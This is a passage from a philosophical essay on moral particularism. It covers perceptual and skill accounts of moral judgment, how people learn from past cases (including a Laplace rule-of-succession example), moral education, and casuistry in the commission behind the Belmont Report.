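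David McNaughton defended a similar account in *Moral Vision* (1988). Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, quotes McNaughton's demand for a "sensitive and detailed examination of each individual case". Dancy likewise tells people to look closely at the case before them and warns against "looking away" to other cases. He has in mind someone who insists on a plainly unjust decision because he made a similar one last time.

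This advice can suggest that the present case contains everything a judge needs. Onora O'Neill objected that moral knowledge would then rest on "mere, sheer perception", and that people who disagreed could only describe how things looked to them. Smith thinks this is a caricature. To see that a little girl is shy, you need concepts you acquired elsewhere. Similarly, Clare might not have noticed anything about Sam if she had never known people to say they were fine when they weren't. So a particularist can let her past shape what she sees, as long as it doesn't determine her verdict.

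### Moral knowledge as a skill

The perceptual account starts with how a situation looks to someone. The skill account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is more about how she classifies acts, reasons about them and carries out her conclusions. On this view, moral knowledge is closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing that something is true. The comparison with cycling, like Leibowitz's with off-road motorcycling, makes it unsurprising that she can't put all her knowledge into words. But the comparison leaves out a good deal. Clare, for example, may have to think about whether to phone Sam's sister, whereas cyclists don't usually deliberate about when to lean.

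Speaking a language is a better comparison. Dancy uses it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, with the word "and" as his example. The word joins two statements in "it rained and we went home", but it does something different in "two and two make four", and something else when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says "And what do you think you are doing?" Dancy denies that these uses share a core meaning. A competent speaker knows a range of contributions the word can make, and new ones don't unsettle her. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make to an act, which helps her recognise a new one when she meets it.

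On this account, training gives a person command of such ranges, and she detects which features matter in the present case and how. She can correct mistakes by comparing cases. Suppose Clare tells Sam's mother about his troubles without asking him, and defends herself by saying that she meant well. Her brother might remind her of a colleague who meant well when he told their boss about her divorce. According to Dancy, such a comparison shows how things may very well be in the present case, not how they must be. Good intentions might count differently in the two cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that Clare was wrong, and she still has to decide whether the cases differ in a way that matters.

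This is more informative than Dancy's "contentless ability", which McKeever and Ridge thought explained nothing. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* similarly objects that Dancy says little about how people revise what they count as a reason when the context changes. In 1993 he appealed to salience, and by 2004 he called the ability to grasp reasons primitive.

Lawton thinks the complaint is misguided. He thinks philosophers are puzzled about particularist competence because unexamined pictures and a craving for generality have made them think they need a theory of it. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants a definition that covers every competent judge, but it is less helpful to a parent who wants to know why some children learn to notice people like Sam and others don't.

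Some philosophers describe the skill more fully, as skill in applying generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such proposals. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and "that's it", then the act is wrong, where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions, and that people need skill to tell when conditions aren't normal, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Both proposals clarify what a skilled judge has learned, but they do so by giving her hedged principles.

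Even a skill that involves no generalisations might consist of knowledge of truths. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is always a kind of knowing that something is the case. Gilbert Ryle denied this in the 1940s, and Jason Stanley has defended it more recently. The encyclopedia notes that, surprisingly, writers on particularism have hardly used this work. Even if Stanley is right, particularism doesn't immediately fail, because the truths a skilled person knows might be about ways of doing things rather than moral principles.

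### Seeing that a sentence is ungrammatical

Most English speakers can see at once that something is wrong with "Sam the umbrella returned has", but few could state the rule it breaks. They learned to spot such errors as children, from people who mostly couldn't state the rule either. McKeever and Ridge use examples of this kind to show that a judgment can seem like perception even in an area that rules govern. So the fact that Clare simply saw what to do doesn't show that no principle was involved.

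The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the perceptual account was probably never meant to show this. It supports particularism less directly. If the best judges don't consciously consult principles, generalists have to explain why principles should be so important to moral theory. But grammar suggests how they might do that. Linguists study rules that speakers don't consult, and nobody thinks this makes the rules unimportant. Some theorists believe people have a moral grammar too.

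McDowell can accept all this, since he never denied that "add 2" is a rule. He thinks morality has no such rules because any moral code will give the wrong answer in some case. We have to assess that claim by trying to write such codes, and how it feels to judge a case is irrelevant to it.

Linguists can state many rules of English and check them against what speakers accept, but moral philosophers have not agreed on anything comparable. So grammar shows that immediate judgment can depend on hidden rules, but it gives us little reason to think that moral judgment does.

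### Acts that nobody has seen

Clare has to decide whether to stay before there is any act of staying for her to see, so it is not obvious how she could perceive that staying would be right. On McDowell's view, she perceives a requirement of the situation she is in, which partly answers the problem because Sam is standing in front of her. But people also judge situations that they only imagine or hear about, as you do when you judge what Clare, a fictional character, did.

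Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, emphasizes that we also respond morally to cases we don't witness. The plight of a child living on the street may strike us as bad whether we see the child or a photograph. We respond in much the same way to an imagined hit-and-run, or to a description of someone screaming abuse at a speaker. These responses differ in vividness, but they seem to involve the same ability. It is simpler to suppose that people have one ability to make moral judgments about what they see, imagine or believe than that they have a special perceptual ability for some cases and another ability for the rest.

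Particularists could stretch the notion of perception to cover these cases. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, treats moral perception as a process that involves imagination, not just the registering of moral properties such as wrongness. This helps explain how we can judge Clare, but it also makes moral perception less like ordinary eyesight. The skill account explains these cases more easily, since a skilled chess player can assess a position she is only imagining.

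### Whether anyone literally sees wrongness

Some philosophers take the comparison with eyesight literally, or nearly so. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that we can genuinely perceive moral phenomena and can gain moral knowledge by doing so. He thinks, for example, that someone who watches soldiers shoot peaceful critics of their government can see the injustice. According to Väyrynen, Audi claims only that people perceive moral properties by perceiving the non-moral properties that ground them.

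Audi thinks people can perceive injustice, but he still accepts moral principles and is not a particularist. The two views are compatible. If people see an injustice by seeing soldiers fire on peaceful critics, it can also be a principle that firing on peaceful critics is unjust. So even if people do perceive injustice, that doesn't settle whether particularism or generalism is correct.

Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral properties figure in perceptual experience itself. One argument for this view, as Väyrynen presents it, compares Norma and Alex, who both see hoodlums set fire to a cat. Norma is horrified, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex cannot feel empathy, but he can tell from the cat's behaviour that it is in distress, and he uses moral norms he has learned to work out that the act is bad. They see the same flames and the same cat, yet their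 experiences differ. Perhaps the best explanation is that Norma perceives the badness and Alex doesn't.

Väyrynen disagrees, and gives the example of a physicist called Marie. When she sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, she "sees" that a proton has gone by without having to work it out. Her training has made the step from the trail to the proton habitual, which can explain this without supposing that her visual experience represents protons. Väyrynen thinks that Norma has made a similar step in thought, which feels immediate because it is closely tied to her horror. His account resembles Smithies's view that we quickly deduce that the act is wrong, though Väyrynen allows that the step may not be an inference.

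He finds support for this in how people check their moral impressions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and you can check by measuring them. To check whether an act only seems wrong, you usually look for a relevant fact you have overlooked or imagine the situation from someone else's point of view, which is what we would expect if you were checking a step in thought.

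Two equal lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them, and moral impressions can be stubborn too. Someone who decided long ago that there is nothing wrong with homosexual affection may still feel disgusted by it. Väyrynen replies that emotions are slow to change, so we can explain the disgust without supposing that the person perceives wrongness. He also doubts that moral impressions are as stubborn as illusions, because many people who come to believe that eating meat is wrong find that it begins to look different to them. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

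*A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014) argues that showing that literal moral perception exists is only half of what we need to treat moral knowledge as perceptual, and that we are unlikely to establish the other half.

None of this refutes McDowell, who said only that virtue is "a sort of" perceptual capacity. He doesn't need wrongness to figure in visual experience. For particularism, it matters more what Norma's step in thought relies on. Väyrynen thinks it relies partly on background moral beliefs. In the simplest version of his account, Norma believes a principle, such as that causing pointless suffering is normally wrong, and seeing the cat prompts her to draw on it. But he offers this version only as an illustration, and he also allows that she may be recognising a pattern she can't articulate. Particularists can accept a step of that kind, though Väyrynen finds it less clear how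 background beliefs could play this role if none of them were general.

### Pain and shoelaces

Telling Clare to look closely is not much help unless she has some idea of what to look at. She could see Sam's shoelaces as well as his face. If any feature can matter in the right context, as Dancy and Little seem to say, it may be hard to explain why she should look at his face first. McKeever and Ridge argue that particularism threatens to "flatten" the moral landscape by putting pain and shoelace colour on a par. Lance and Little also take this worry seriously. They think a morally wise person understands that pain has a deeper connection with wrongness than shoelace colour does.

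Dancy answers that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour isn't. Some reasons, he says, "arrive switched on", and others need something to switch them on. Pain can count in favour of an act, for example as part of an athletic achievement, but then something has to explain why. This distinction would help guide attention. Clare could start with signs of distress, check for anything that stops them from mattering, and ignore the shoelaces unless she had a special reason not to.

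McKeever and Ridge doubt that particularists can base this distinction on the nature of the reasons themselves, since on their view needing an enabler is the same as being open to a disabler. They are more sympathetic to a pragmatic version of the distinction. That version may be enough if particularists want to say only that pain and shoelaces differ in the circumstances we actually live in, but not if the difference has to hold in every possible world. Clare needs guidance only in the actual world, so the pragmatic version may give her all she needs.

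Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, argues that the objection fails at the outset because holism doesn't imply that every feature is a reason somewhere. Even if there are no true principles, because any accurate one would have to be infinitely long, some features might never be reasons. An infinite list can leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out 3.

Hicks also distinguishes between features that matter directly and those that matter only through other things. Suppose Pat assaults a stranger in the mistaken belief that she is defending herself, partly because she has seen his neo-Nazi tattoo. The pain she causes matters directly, but the tattoo matters only through things such as the fear it causes. Particularists can likewise say that shoelaces may matter because of what they lead to, but never in their own right. Utilitarians would agree, and Hicks sees no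 reason why particularists can't share this view with them.

This reply shows that particularists needn't put pain and shoelaces on a par. It doesn't explain how Clare knows which features matter directly, and Hicks says that the minimal form of particularism she defends doesn't cover moral competence. A minor problem is that if shoelace colour can never matter directly, then "shoelace colour never matters in its own right" is a true moral generalisation, and some particularists may not want to accept even that.

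Alan Thomas, another particularist, accepts the conclusion. According to Hicks, Thomas told McKeever and Ridge that "the normative landscape is flat" and that this is no objection to particularism. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, doesn't think any of the existing replies gives the landscape an overall shape, but argues that nobody needs it to have one. People only have to decide about the situation they are in, and they can do so by comparing the weights of the reasons there.

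Tuck seems right that, for one evening, Clare can compare Sam's distress with the party without knowing how distress counts everywhere. But she can only compare the reasons she has noticed. Tuck thinks that we simply accept that some things are reasons, with no further account of why, and this doesn't explain how Clare comes to notice them. She probably looks at faces because she has learned that distress usually matters. A particularist can call this a rule of thumb, but it is still a generalization that she brings to the situation.

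### What immediate judgment reveals about how people judge

If you asked Clare how she knew she should stay, she might say that she just saw it. Reports like this are good evidence that she didn't consciously consult a principle, but much weaker evidence about what else was going on.

Väyrynen describes two wine experts, Greg and Michael. Greg tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis. Michael says he can also taste the fineness itself. Both can recognise a fine wine, and Väyrynen sees no good reason to think that either has training or knowledge the other lacks. Michael's judgment may simply come faster and be more closely tied to his enjoyment. If so, people with the same ability can give quite different reports of what it is like to use it.

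People who have learned very different things can also give similar reports, and may all say that they can just tell. Marie knows a physical theory that connects vapour trails with protons, and could explain it if asked. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them couldn't state. *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* discusses chicken sexers, who sort male chicks from female ones without being conscious of the precise cues they use.

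In *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, Lyons calls this kind of knowledge "intuition", or "knowing without knowing how you know". He thinks it somewhat unlikely that people perceive many evaluative properties but highly plausible that they intuit them, and that the resulting judgments have much the same standing as perceptual ones would. So Clare can know that she should stay even if she doesn't know how she knows. For the same reason, she is not the best person to ask whether she relied on a principle. She might have learned one about friends in trouble and used it so often that she no longer noticed it, and the evening with Sam would have felt the same to her.

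## What past cases can teach someone who has no principles

Particularists agree that experience makes people better judges, but their theory makes this hard to explain. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson 2016) quotes Dancy's 1993 claim that the behaviour of a reason in a new case "cannot be predicted from its behavior elsewhere". If a promise that counted yesterday may count for nothing today, it isn't obvious why yesterday's verdict should bear on today's. Smith points out that this closely resembles Hume's doubt that knowledge of past facts could rationally support beliefs about new ones.

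Dancy still thought past cases could be useful. He thought it would be surprising if long moral experience did nothing to sharpen a person's sensitivity, just as it would be if long experience in garages were no help to a mechanic. He also thought that if philosophers can't make sense of how people reason from cases, the fault lies with the philosophers.

### Cases as reminders

Dancy took up the problem in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985). One of his examples is an argument that Britain should return the Elgin Marbles to Greece. Suppose a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and pockets the money. When the orphan grows up, he asks for his property back. Whatever the law says, the collector seems to have some moral obligation to return it. On this argument, Britain likewise ought to return the Marbles.

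Dancy thinks it is hopeless to draw a principle from the story and apply it to the Marbles, as a generalist would. The story leaves out most of what would be true of an actual estate, and the Marbles have a long history, any part of which might stop the shared features from mattering. We could rule this out if we knew that the real case had the same relevant features as the story and no others. But then we would already know what matters in the real case and wouldn't need the story.

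This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the story settles what Britain ought to do overall, but it is weaker against someone like Ross, who would take the story to establish only a prima facie duty. If getting property from a dishonest trustee always counts in favour of returning it, we can know that it counts in the case of the Marbles before we know what else matters there. Dancy would deny that it always counts, but only by appealing to holism again.

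Dancy proposes that we learn from a case that a feature can matter. On this view, a moral principle is only "a reminder of the sort of importance that a property can have". An experienced person has many such reminders and can use them as a checklist to avoid overlooking anything. McKeever and Ridge also gave their wise person a checklist, but theirs was complete and included what would cancel each reason. Dancy's is open-ended and doesn't specify how any item will count in a particular case.

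### Why "it can matter" may be too weak

Väyrynen's worry that the next case could still go either way applies to these reminders as well as to records of past cases. Rebecca Stangl argued this in detail in 2006, and *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles* (Kuusela 2021) sets out her objections. Almost anything can matter in suitable circumstances. If folding your hands three times in an hour could be an act of bravery in some situation, then "folding your hands three times in an hour is good" is as true a reminder as "bravery is good". Such reminders are also almost impossible to refute, because one favourable case establishes them however many unfavourable cases there are.

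Particularists could say instead that some features matter by default. But that is a claim about how a feature generally matters, and one case doesn't seem enough to establish it. On Margaret Little's view, as Stangl presents it, people infer these defaults from many cases. For example, we rarely come across a stabbing that isn't cruel, so we presume that the next one will be cruel too. Yet people also seem to learn from single cases. Someone who thinks that bullying toughens children up may change her mind for good after seeing one child bullied.

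Kuusela replies that Stangl fails to separate forming a principle from finding out whether it is true. You can form the principle "lying is wrong" from a single lie by picking out the feature that interests you and dropping all reference to the people, time and place. Testing it requires considering other cases. The principle is true if verdicts that agree with it would generally be true. This answers the hand-folding example, since one odd case may suggest the principle but ordinary cases count against it. It also explains how one case of bullying can be enough. A clear case shows what bullying does to a person, and so why it is wrong.

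Kuusela thinks we should consider other cases of lying to find what the wrong ones have in common, not to count them. A count might support the presumption that most lies are wrong, but it would not show which lies are wrong or why. Perhaps, as Kant might say, lies interfere with people's ability to pursue their own goals by misleading them about their options. That would also explain why it may be all right to lie to someone whose goals are immoral.

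This is a much better account of learning than Dancy's, but it is closer to generalism. The learner ends up with something that sounds a lot like one of Väyrynen's hedged principles, which explain their own exceptions. Kuusela still regards the account as particularist, because people can judge without such principles and nobody can specify in advance every case where they apply. He adds that, strictly speaking, the features of an act justify a verdict, and the principle only draws attention to them.

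### Nineteen broken promises out of twenty

A particularist who wants to avoid principles might try counting past cases. Holism is the view that a feature's force can vary, which leaves open how often it does. Suppose Rosa has no principles but an excellent memory. She remembers twenty acts that broke a promise. In nineteen of them, breaking the promise counted against the act, even if something else sometimes outweighed it. In the other case, a boy had promised to help his friends steal a bicycle and then stayed at home.

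The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession tells Rosa what to expect next. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}=\frac{19+1}{20+2}\approx 0.91$$

The rule comes from treating the true proportion p as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Rosa's record makes some values of p more likely than others, in proportion to p¹⁹(1 − p). Her expectation for the next case is the average of p with these weights:

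$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{20}(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{19}(1-p)\,dp}=\frac{1/462}{1/420}=\frac{20}{22}$$

So Rosa can conclude something stronger than "it can matter". But the figure depends on the assumption that the next case and the first twenty are all drawn at random from the same population.

Now Rosa hears that Leo, who owns a café, has broken a promise to pay two men £200 a week. She is about 91 per cent confident that this counts against what he did. Then she learns that the men extorted the promise by threatening to burn the café down. Most people would say that the promise never counted. None of Rosa's twenty cases involved a threat, so her record gives her no evidence of how threats affect a promise. If she treats extorted promises as a separate kind, she has seen none, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. This agrees with Väyrynen's complaint that the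 case could go either way.

She can also go wrong by relying on the figure of 0.91 when she never hears about the threats. Suppose she moves to a town where gangs have extorted half of all promises, and the other half count as often as promises did at home. The right figure for a randomly chosen promise there is about 0.45, but she could not learn this from her record.

Rosa can't just check whether a new case is like the old ones, because every case is new in some way. Leo may also have been the first person in her record to make a promise on a Thursday, or while wearing an apron. If any new feature took a case out of the population, she could never use the figure, and if no new feature did, she would have to apply it to Leo. So she needs to know that threats matter and that clothing and the day of the week don't.

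The assumption about the population is not a moral principle. Statisticians make the same assumption about light bulbs, and it doesn't explain why anything is wrong. But Rosa can't use statistics alone to decide whether it holds for Leo, because she has to judge whether a threat makes a moral difference. A generalist will say she needs a principle for this, such as "extorted promises don't count", while a particularist will say she only needs to see that the threats matter here. The example doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that a tally can't replace moral judgment.

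### What Rosa might keep from a case

A tally is only one of the things that past cases might leave behind. The others would help Rosa with Leo in different ways.

| What Rosa keeps | What she can say about Leo | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rule: a promise counts unless it was forced or immoral | His promise didn't count | A way to tell force from hard bargaining |
| An expectation: 19 out of 20 | 0.91, or 0.5 if threats make a new kind of case | A way to tell which cases belong together |
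| A comparison: a man who hands his wallet to a mugger hasn't given him a present | Leo hasn't really given his word either | A reason to think this likeness matters more than others |
| A better-trained eye | She notices the threats and sees that they matter | A way to find out when her eye has misled her |

The rule gives the clearest answer, but applying it still takes judgment. Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, defends a rule of this kind but warns against treating a weak bargaining position as coercion. If Leo had been desperate for a loan and had promised to repay it on hard terms, his promise would still bind him. Otherwise nobody would lend to desperate people, since their promises would be worthless. Rosa could learn the words of Hooker's rule without learning that a weak bargaining position isn't coercion.

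Rosa learns something about Leo from the case of the mugger that she could not learn from twenty broken promises, even though the mugger has nothing to do with promises and so isn't in her tally. Lawyers argue from precedents in a similar way. According to Jackson, Marcello Guarini objects that people can judge such similarities only by relying on general standards. Perhaps the mugger seems relevant because Rosa already accepts that people can't give anything away under threat.

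Dancy denies that a comparison needs a standard. Smith describes Dancy's example of two architects, each of whom has designed a house and a block of flats. The question is whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks of flats. Listing the similarities won't settle it, because some matter more than others, and Dancy thinks there is no method for deciding which. Yet people can know the answer. Smith asks what makes one such judgment better than another, and borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's suggestion that you are making a real judgment of likeness only if you are prepared to withdraw it when you can't persuade others of it. This test seems reasonable for buildings but is less reassuring in morality, where whole societies have agreed that slaves were relevantly like cattle.

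Comparisons are also harder to use than rules. Kuusela likens a principle to a measuring rod, which lets you compare the lengths of two objects without putting them side by side. A remembered case includes many irrelevant details, which can confuse the person making the comparison. A principle also lets someone deal with situations unlike any she has experienced.

### What to tell a child

Rosa is an adult with twenty judged cases behind her. Children start with much less, and Hooker doubts that particularists will ever be able to explain how children learn. Parents usually say "lying is bad", not "lying is bad on this particular occasion". Hooker says children are grateful for this, because they want to know what will anger the bigger people around them. Telling them that any fact can matter would be little help. They hope that only a fairly small number of facts matter, and they want to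 know which ones matter in which kinds of case.

Ross claimed that people first recognise that keeping this or that promise is right, and only later arrive at the general principle. Hooker knows of no good argument for this order. Even if the first people to make moral judgments started with particular acts, almost everyone since has learned general principles first. He accepts that you can believe a promise counts here without believing that promises always count, but not the other way round. This doesn't show that anyone has direct knowledge of the particular case.

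Hooker is right that adults teach children with general sentences, but it doesn't follow that the children learn a principle. A child who has heard that lying is bad still has to find out that bluffing at cards is fine, and she will probably learn this from cases. Parents also say "that was unkind" about a single act. Hooker relies on everyday observation, but it would take experiments to find out how much of a rule children extract from all this.

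Hooker's second argument is about whether other people can rely on someone who has learned no rules. Suppose a farmer called Patty asks you to help bring in her crop and promises to help with yours next month. Neither the law nor her reputation will make her keep her word, and all you know about her is that she lives by particularism. Another farmer, Gerry, makes the same offer, and he accepts principles like Ross's. Hooker would rather deal with Gerry, because although Gerry might let you down to save the life of someone close to him, Patty might think any fact at all cancels her promise.

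Most people would too, but this doesn't show that Patty is a worse judge. Hooker himself says that his argument doesn't assume she will make more mistakes, and that someone who never broke a promise would be even more dependable than Gerry but would sometimes be wrong. The argument also depends on knowing nothing about Patty's past. Hooker has particularist friends whom he trusts completely because he has seen how they behave. People who watched Patty for long enough could learn from her past behavior, as Rosa did with promises.

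### Learning through habits

Dancy says very little about moral education. Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, quotes his remark that for adults "it is probably too late", since principles have already corrupted them. Bakhurst (2005), in *Particularism and Moral Education*, makes the related complaint that saying a competent judge knows what sorts of difference certain features make in different situations doesn't explain what this competence consists of.

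Jackson looks for an answer in the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. In 1909 Dewey reported an experienced educator's complaint that children left school without "a mental perspective", so that all facts seemed equally important to them. Dewey thought people acquire this perspective by forming habits, and that a habit affects what they notice even when they aren't acting on it. Someone who uses a wheelchair doesn't need a rule about steps to see at once that a building has three at its entrance, though someone used to walking may hardly notice them.

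Kindness could work the same way. Jackson describes a project at his daughter's church, where children raise money to buy livestock for families in need. They find out what the families lack, choose animals that would help, and organise the fundraising, while adults and other children support or question what they do. A child who takes part in enough such projects may start to notice what people need without being told. The group's traditions guide her, but she learns them as shared ways of responding rather than as a list of principles.

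This account is more informative than Dancy's "contentless ability" because it describes what children do and who corrects them. It also fits Rosa's better-trained eye. But people form bad habits the same way they form good ones. A child who grew up among extortionists might learn to see Leo's refusal to pay as an insult, and the adults around her would agree. Particularists therefore still have to explain how a person could discover that her upbringing had taught her to notice the wrong things.

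Talking about reasons may help. Bakhurst (2022) argues that ordinary reasons are sufficient in themselves, but that philosophical ideas can help people see their significance, including ideas from Aristotle and Kant's "formula of humanity", which forbids treating people merely as means. If someone told the child that the two men were using Leo merely as a source of money, she might begin to see why the threats matter. On Bakhurst's view, the threats would be a good enough reason even if she had never heard of Kant.

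### Learning through imagination

Stories can also change how someone sees a situation, and Jackson thinks Dancy's reminders can't explain this. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and sends her husband Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who had many flocks but took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David demands that the rich man be punished, and Nathan answers, "You are the man!" Jackson asks what the story reminded David of, since David already knew how powerful he was and how vulnerable Uriah was, and had used both facts to get what he wanted.

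Jackson turns to Dewey's account of art for an alternative. On this account, a work of art organises its materials and challenges the audience to organise their own experience similarly. David may have seen his conduct as normal for a king. After judging the rich man, he had a different story about it and could see it as theft, though he had learned no new facts about what he had done.

David's case doesn't clearly count against the idea that past cases work as reminders. David knew that Uriah was vulnerable, but he may have forgotten that this was a reason to leave him alone, and Nathan's story could have reminded him. A generalist can give an even simpler explanation, that David already accepted a principle against taking what little the weak have but applied it to everyone except himself until Nathan pointed out the inconsistency.

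Jackson's example of a dying grandfather fits his account better. After years of treatment for cancer, the grandfather decides to stop chemotherapy. His twelve-year-old grandson has always thought of the illness as a fight, so he sees the decision as cowardly surrender. The boy's parents tell him stories of people who faced death bravely, such as Socrates, in which death is an uncertain point on a journey and not an enemy. The stories give him a second way of understanding the decision, and he can ask which makes better sense of it. He isn't supposed to infer that his grandfather is right because Socrates was.

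Here the boy learns something that is neither a rule nor a new item on a checklist. It is less clear how he should choose between the stories. Dancy judges an account of a situation by its coherence, but David's story about the privileges of kings may have been coherent too. Similarly, someone who thinks Britain should keep the Elgin Marbles could replace the orphan with a neighbour who rescues a painting from a damp house. People can imagine both stories, but they still need judgment to decide which one fits.

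### General virtues without general duties

Perhaps people do learn something general from cases, but about character rather than acts. In *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, Sandis (2021) combines particularism about actions with generalism about character traits. He accepts directives such as "be honest" but denies that the honesty of an act must always count in its favour. Sandis says that, as far as this view can guide people, it shows them what a better version of themselves might look like rather than telling them how to act.

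This would give the parents Hooker describes something general to say to their children, and it would explain why people learn so much from admirable characters in stories. Rosa could also keep the directive "be trustworthy" after hearing about Leo. She would not need to add an exception for extortion, because a trustworthy person can refuse to pay gangsters.

Not everyone thinks the two halves of the view fit together. The Aristotelian Society's *Virtue and Particularity* outlines a reply in which Sophie Grace Chappell extends her criticisms of Dancy to Sandis. Hooker's discussion of Patty suggests another difficulty. He thinks being trustworthy may partly consist in giving some weight to every informed, uncoerced and reasonable promise you make. If so, anyone who teaches Rosa to be trustworthy has also taught her a general principle about promises. To avoid this, Sandis would have to say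 that a perfectly trustworthy person could sometimes give such a promise no weight.

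## Casuistry and legal precedent: reasoning from cases in practice

Rosa is an invented example, but real ethics committees and courts also decide new cases in light of old ones, and they keep records. Casuistry, from the Latin word for "case", is the practice of settling moral questions by comparing cases. Roman, Jewish and Catholic writers long practised it. It fell into disrepute after about 1650 and returned in the 1980s, largely because of what two men thought they had observed while working on an American government commission.

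### Eleven commissioners

In 1974 the US Congress set up a National Commission to work out what researchers may do to human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. One member, Albert Jonsen, was a Catholic priest who taught medical ethics, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on the staff. Jonsen and Toulmin later wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

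Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that the commissioners, whom many people had expected to argue endlessly, came close to agreeing on almost everything as long as they took one difficult kind of case at a time and compared it with easier ones. But they disagreed about which principles justified their recommendations. The Catholics cited Catholic principles, the humanists cited humanist ones, and, in Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He had already told the story in "The Tyranny of Principles" (1981), which the Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Consensus* (1995) quotes in a discussion of how people with conflicting moral outlooks can still reach a consensus.

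Toulmin noticed that the commissioners were surer of their shared verdicts, such as those about consent in research on five-year-olds, than of the principles supposedly supporting them. He concluded that the principles added no certainty to the verdicts. He came to suspect that people cite principles mainly to connect a moral verdict with their other beliefs, such as religious ones. Gaffney writes in a review of *The Abuse of Casuistry* that its authors became convinced that going straight to cases gets better results than applying general principles.

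Toulmin may well be right about where the commissioners' certainty came from, but his story doesn't show that they judged without principles. The Catholics may have relied on Catholic principles and the humanists on humanist ones, and both sets may have led to the same conclusion about five-year-olds. Or all eleven may have followed a principle that none of them stated.

### How a casuist reaches a verdict

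According to Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, the casuist starts with paradigm cases, whose verdicts nobody disputes, and compares the new case with them. For medical research on children, this might go as follows:

1. Find the paradigms. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see what the disease would do. That was clearly wrong. On the other side, the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether a tall glass held more water than a wide one, and hardly anyone minds.
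2. Put other cases between them, such as taking a little blood from a healthy child, or performing a spinal tap on her.
3. Ask how each case is like the paradigms and how it differs. A spinal tap is riskier than a question about water, and a healthy child gets nothing out of it. But a child with leukaemia may have had several already, so one more would frighten her less, and the results might help other children with leukaemia.
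4. Give a verdict. It will be firm close to a paradigm and more tentative in the middle, and later casuists can use it as a comparison in turn.

In a 2004 interview for HHS, the US health department, Toulmin recalled a young lawyer telling a public hearing that all research on young children was unacceptable. Afterwards the commissioners told one another that they had to find some way of "decriminalizing Piaget". Piaget's harmless research was enough for them to reject the lawyer's sweeping principle. Generalists can welcome this, since they also test principles against cases.

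Tuskegee's part is harder to establish. Toulmin thought it gave the commissioners an undoubtedly wicked example with which to compare harder cases. Tom Beauchamp, another philosopher on the staff, called it "a big red flag" in his interview for the same series, HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, but doubted that it helped the commission much in deciding about children or prisoners. Jonsen told HHS that it was a constant echo in their thinking, and explained what was wrong with it in terms of principles: nobody had consented, the men got no benefit, and the doctors had exploited people who were already badly deprived. The three insiders thus remembered the same case as a paradigm, a warning and an illustration of principles. Their recollections are weak evidence of what led the commissioners to their verdicts, because they were speaking more than twenty-five years later and Toulmin misdescribed the study,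 saying that the doctors had injected its subjects with cancerous substances.

### The Belmont Report

Congress had told the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research, and the commission did so in the Belmont Report. The report lists three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly.

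Beauchamp, who wrote most of the report, joined the staff after the retreat. He asked the staff director what the three principles meant. The director said he wasn't sure, that he wasn't sure the commission was either, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out. Beauchamp recalled that the commissioners agreed completely on the three words, but not on what they meant or how they were related. This is almost the reverse of Toulmin's story, but both may be true, because people can share headings as vague as "justice" without being able to derive a verdict about five-year-olds from them.

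Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, also describes a disagreement that comparing cases did not resolve. For about a year the commission could not agree on how much risk researchers could impose on children who would not benefit. Some members argued that strict limits would halt research on childhood diseases. Others answered that taking serious risks with children for the sake of science meant using them without their consent. Nine of the eleven members eventually accepted research with slightly more than minimal risk, provided that the procedures were similar to ones the children had already experienced and that the results were likely to be important for understanding their condition. The other two dissented on principle. One of them, the lawyer Robert Turtle, objected that the majority's rationale was strictly utilitarian and would further burden children who were already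 sick.

Toulmin could reply that he claimed only near-agreement, and that the majority's conditions sound like the product of comparing cases. "Slightly more than minimal" and "similar to what they have experienced" mean little until someone has a particular procedure in mind. Beauchamp also says that the commission finished its work on children well before the Belmont Report, and that he kept that argument in mind throughout the writing of the report. He repeatedly checked his drafts against the earlier reports to avoid contradicting them. To that extent, the commission fitted its statement of principles to its earlier verdicts.

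Jonsen says in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that members of the commission behind the report believed as "principalists" but "worked as casuists". In his account, they thought the principles held in general but allowed exceptions in rare circumstances. Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Tom L. Beauchamp* mentions continuing debate over whether the commission's reports on vulnerable groups were more principle-based or more casuistical.

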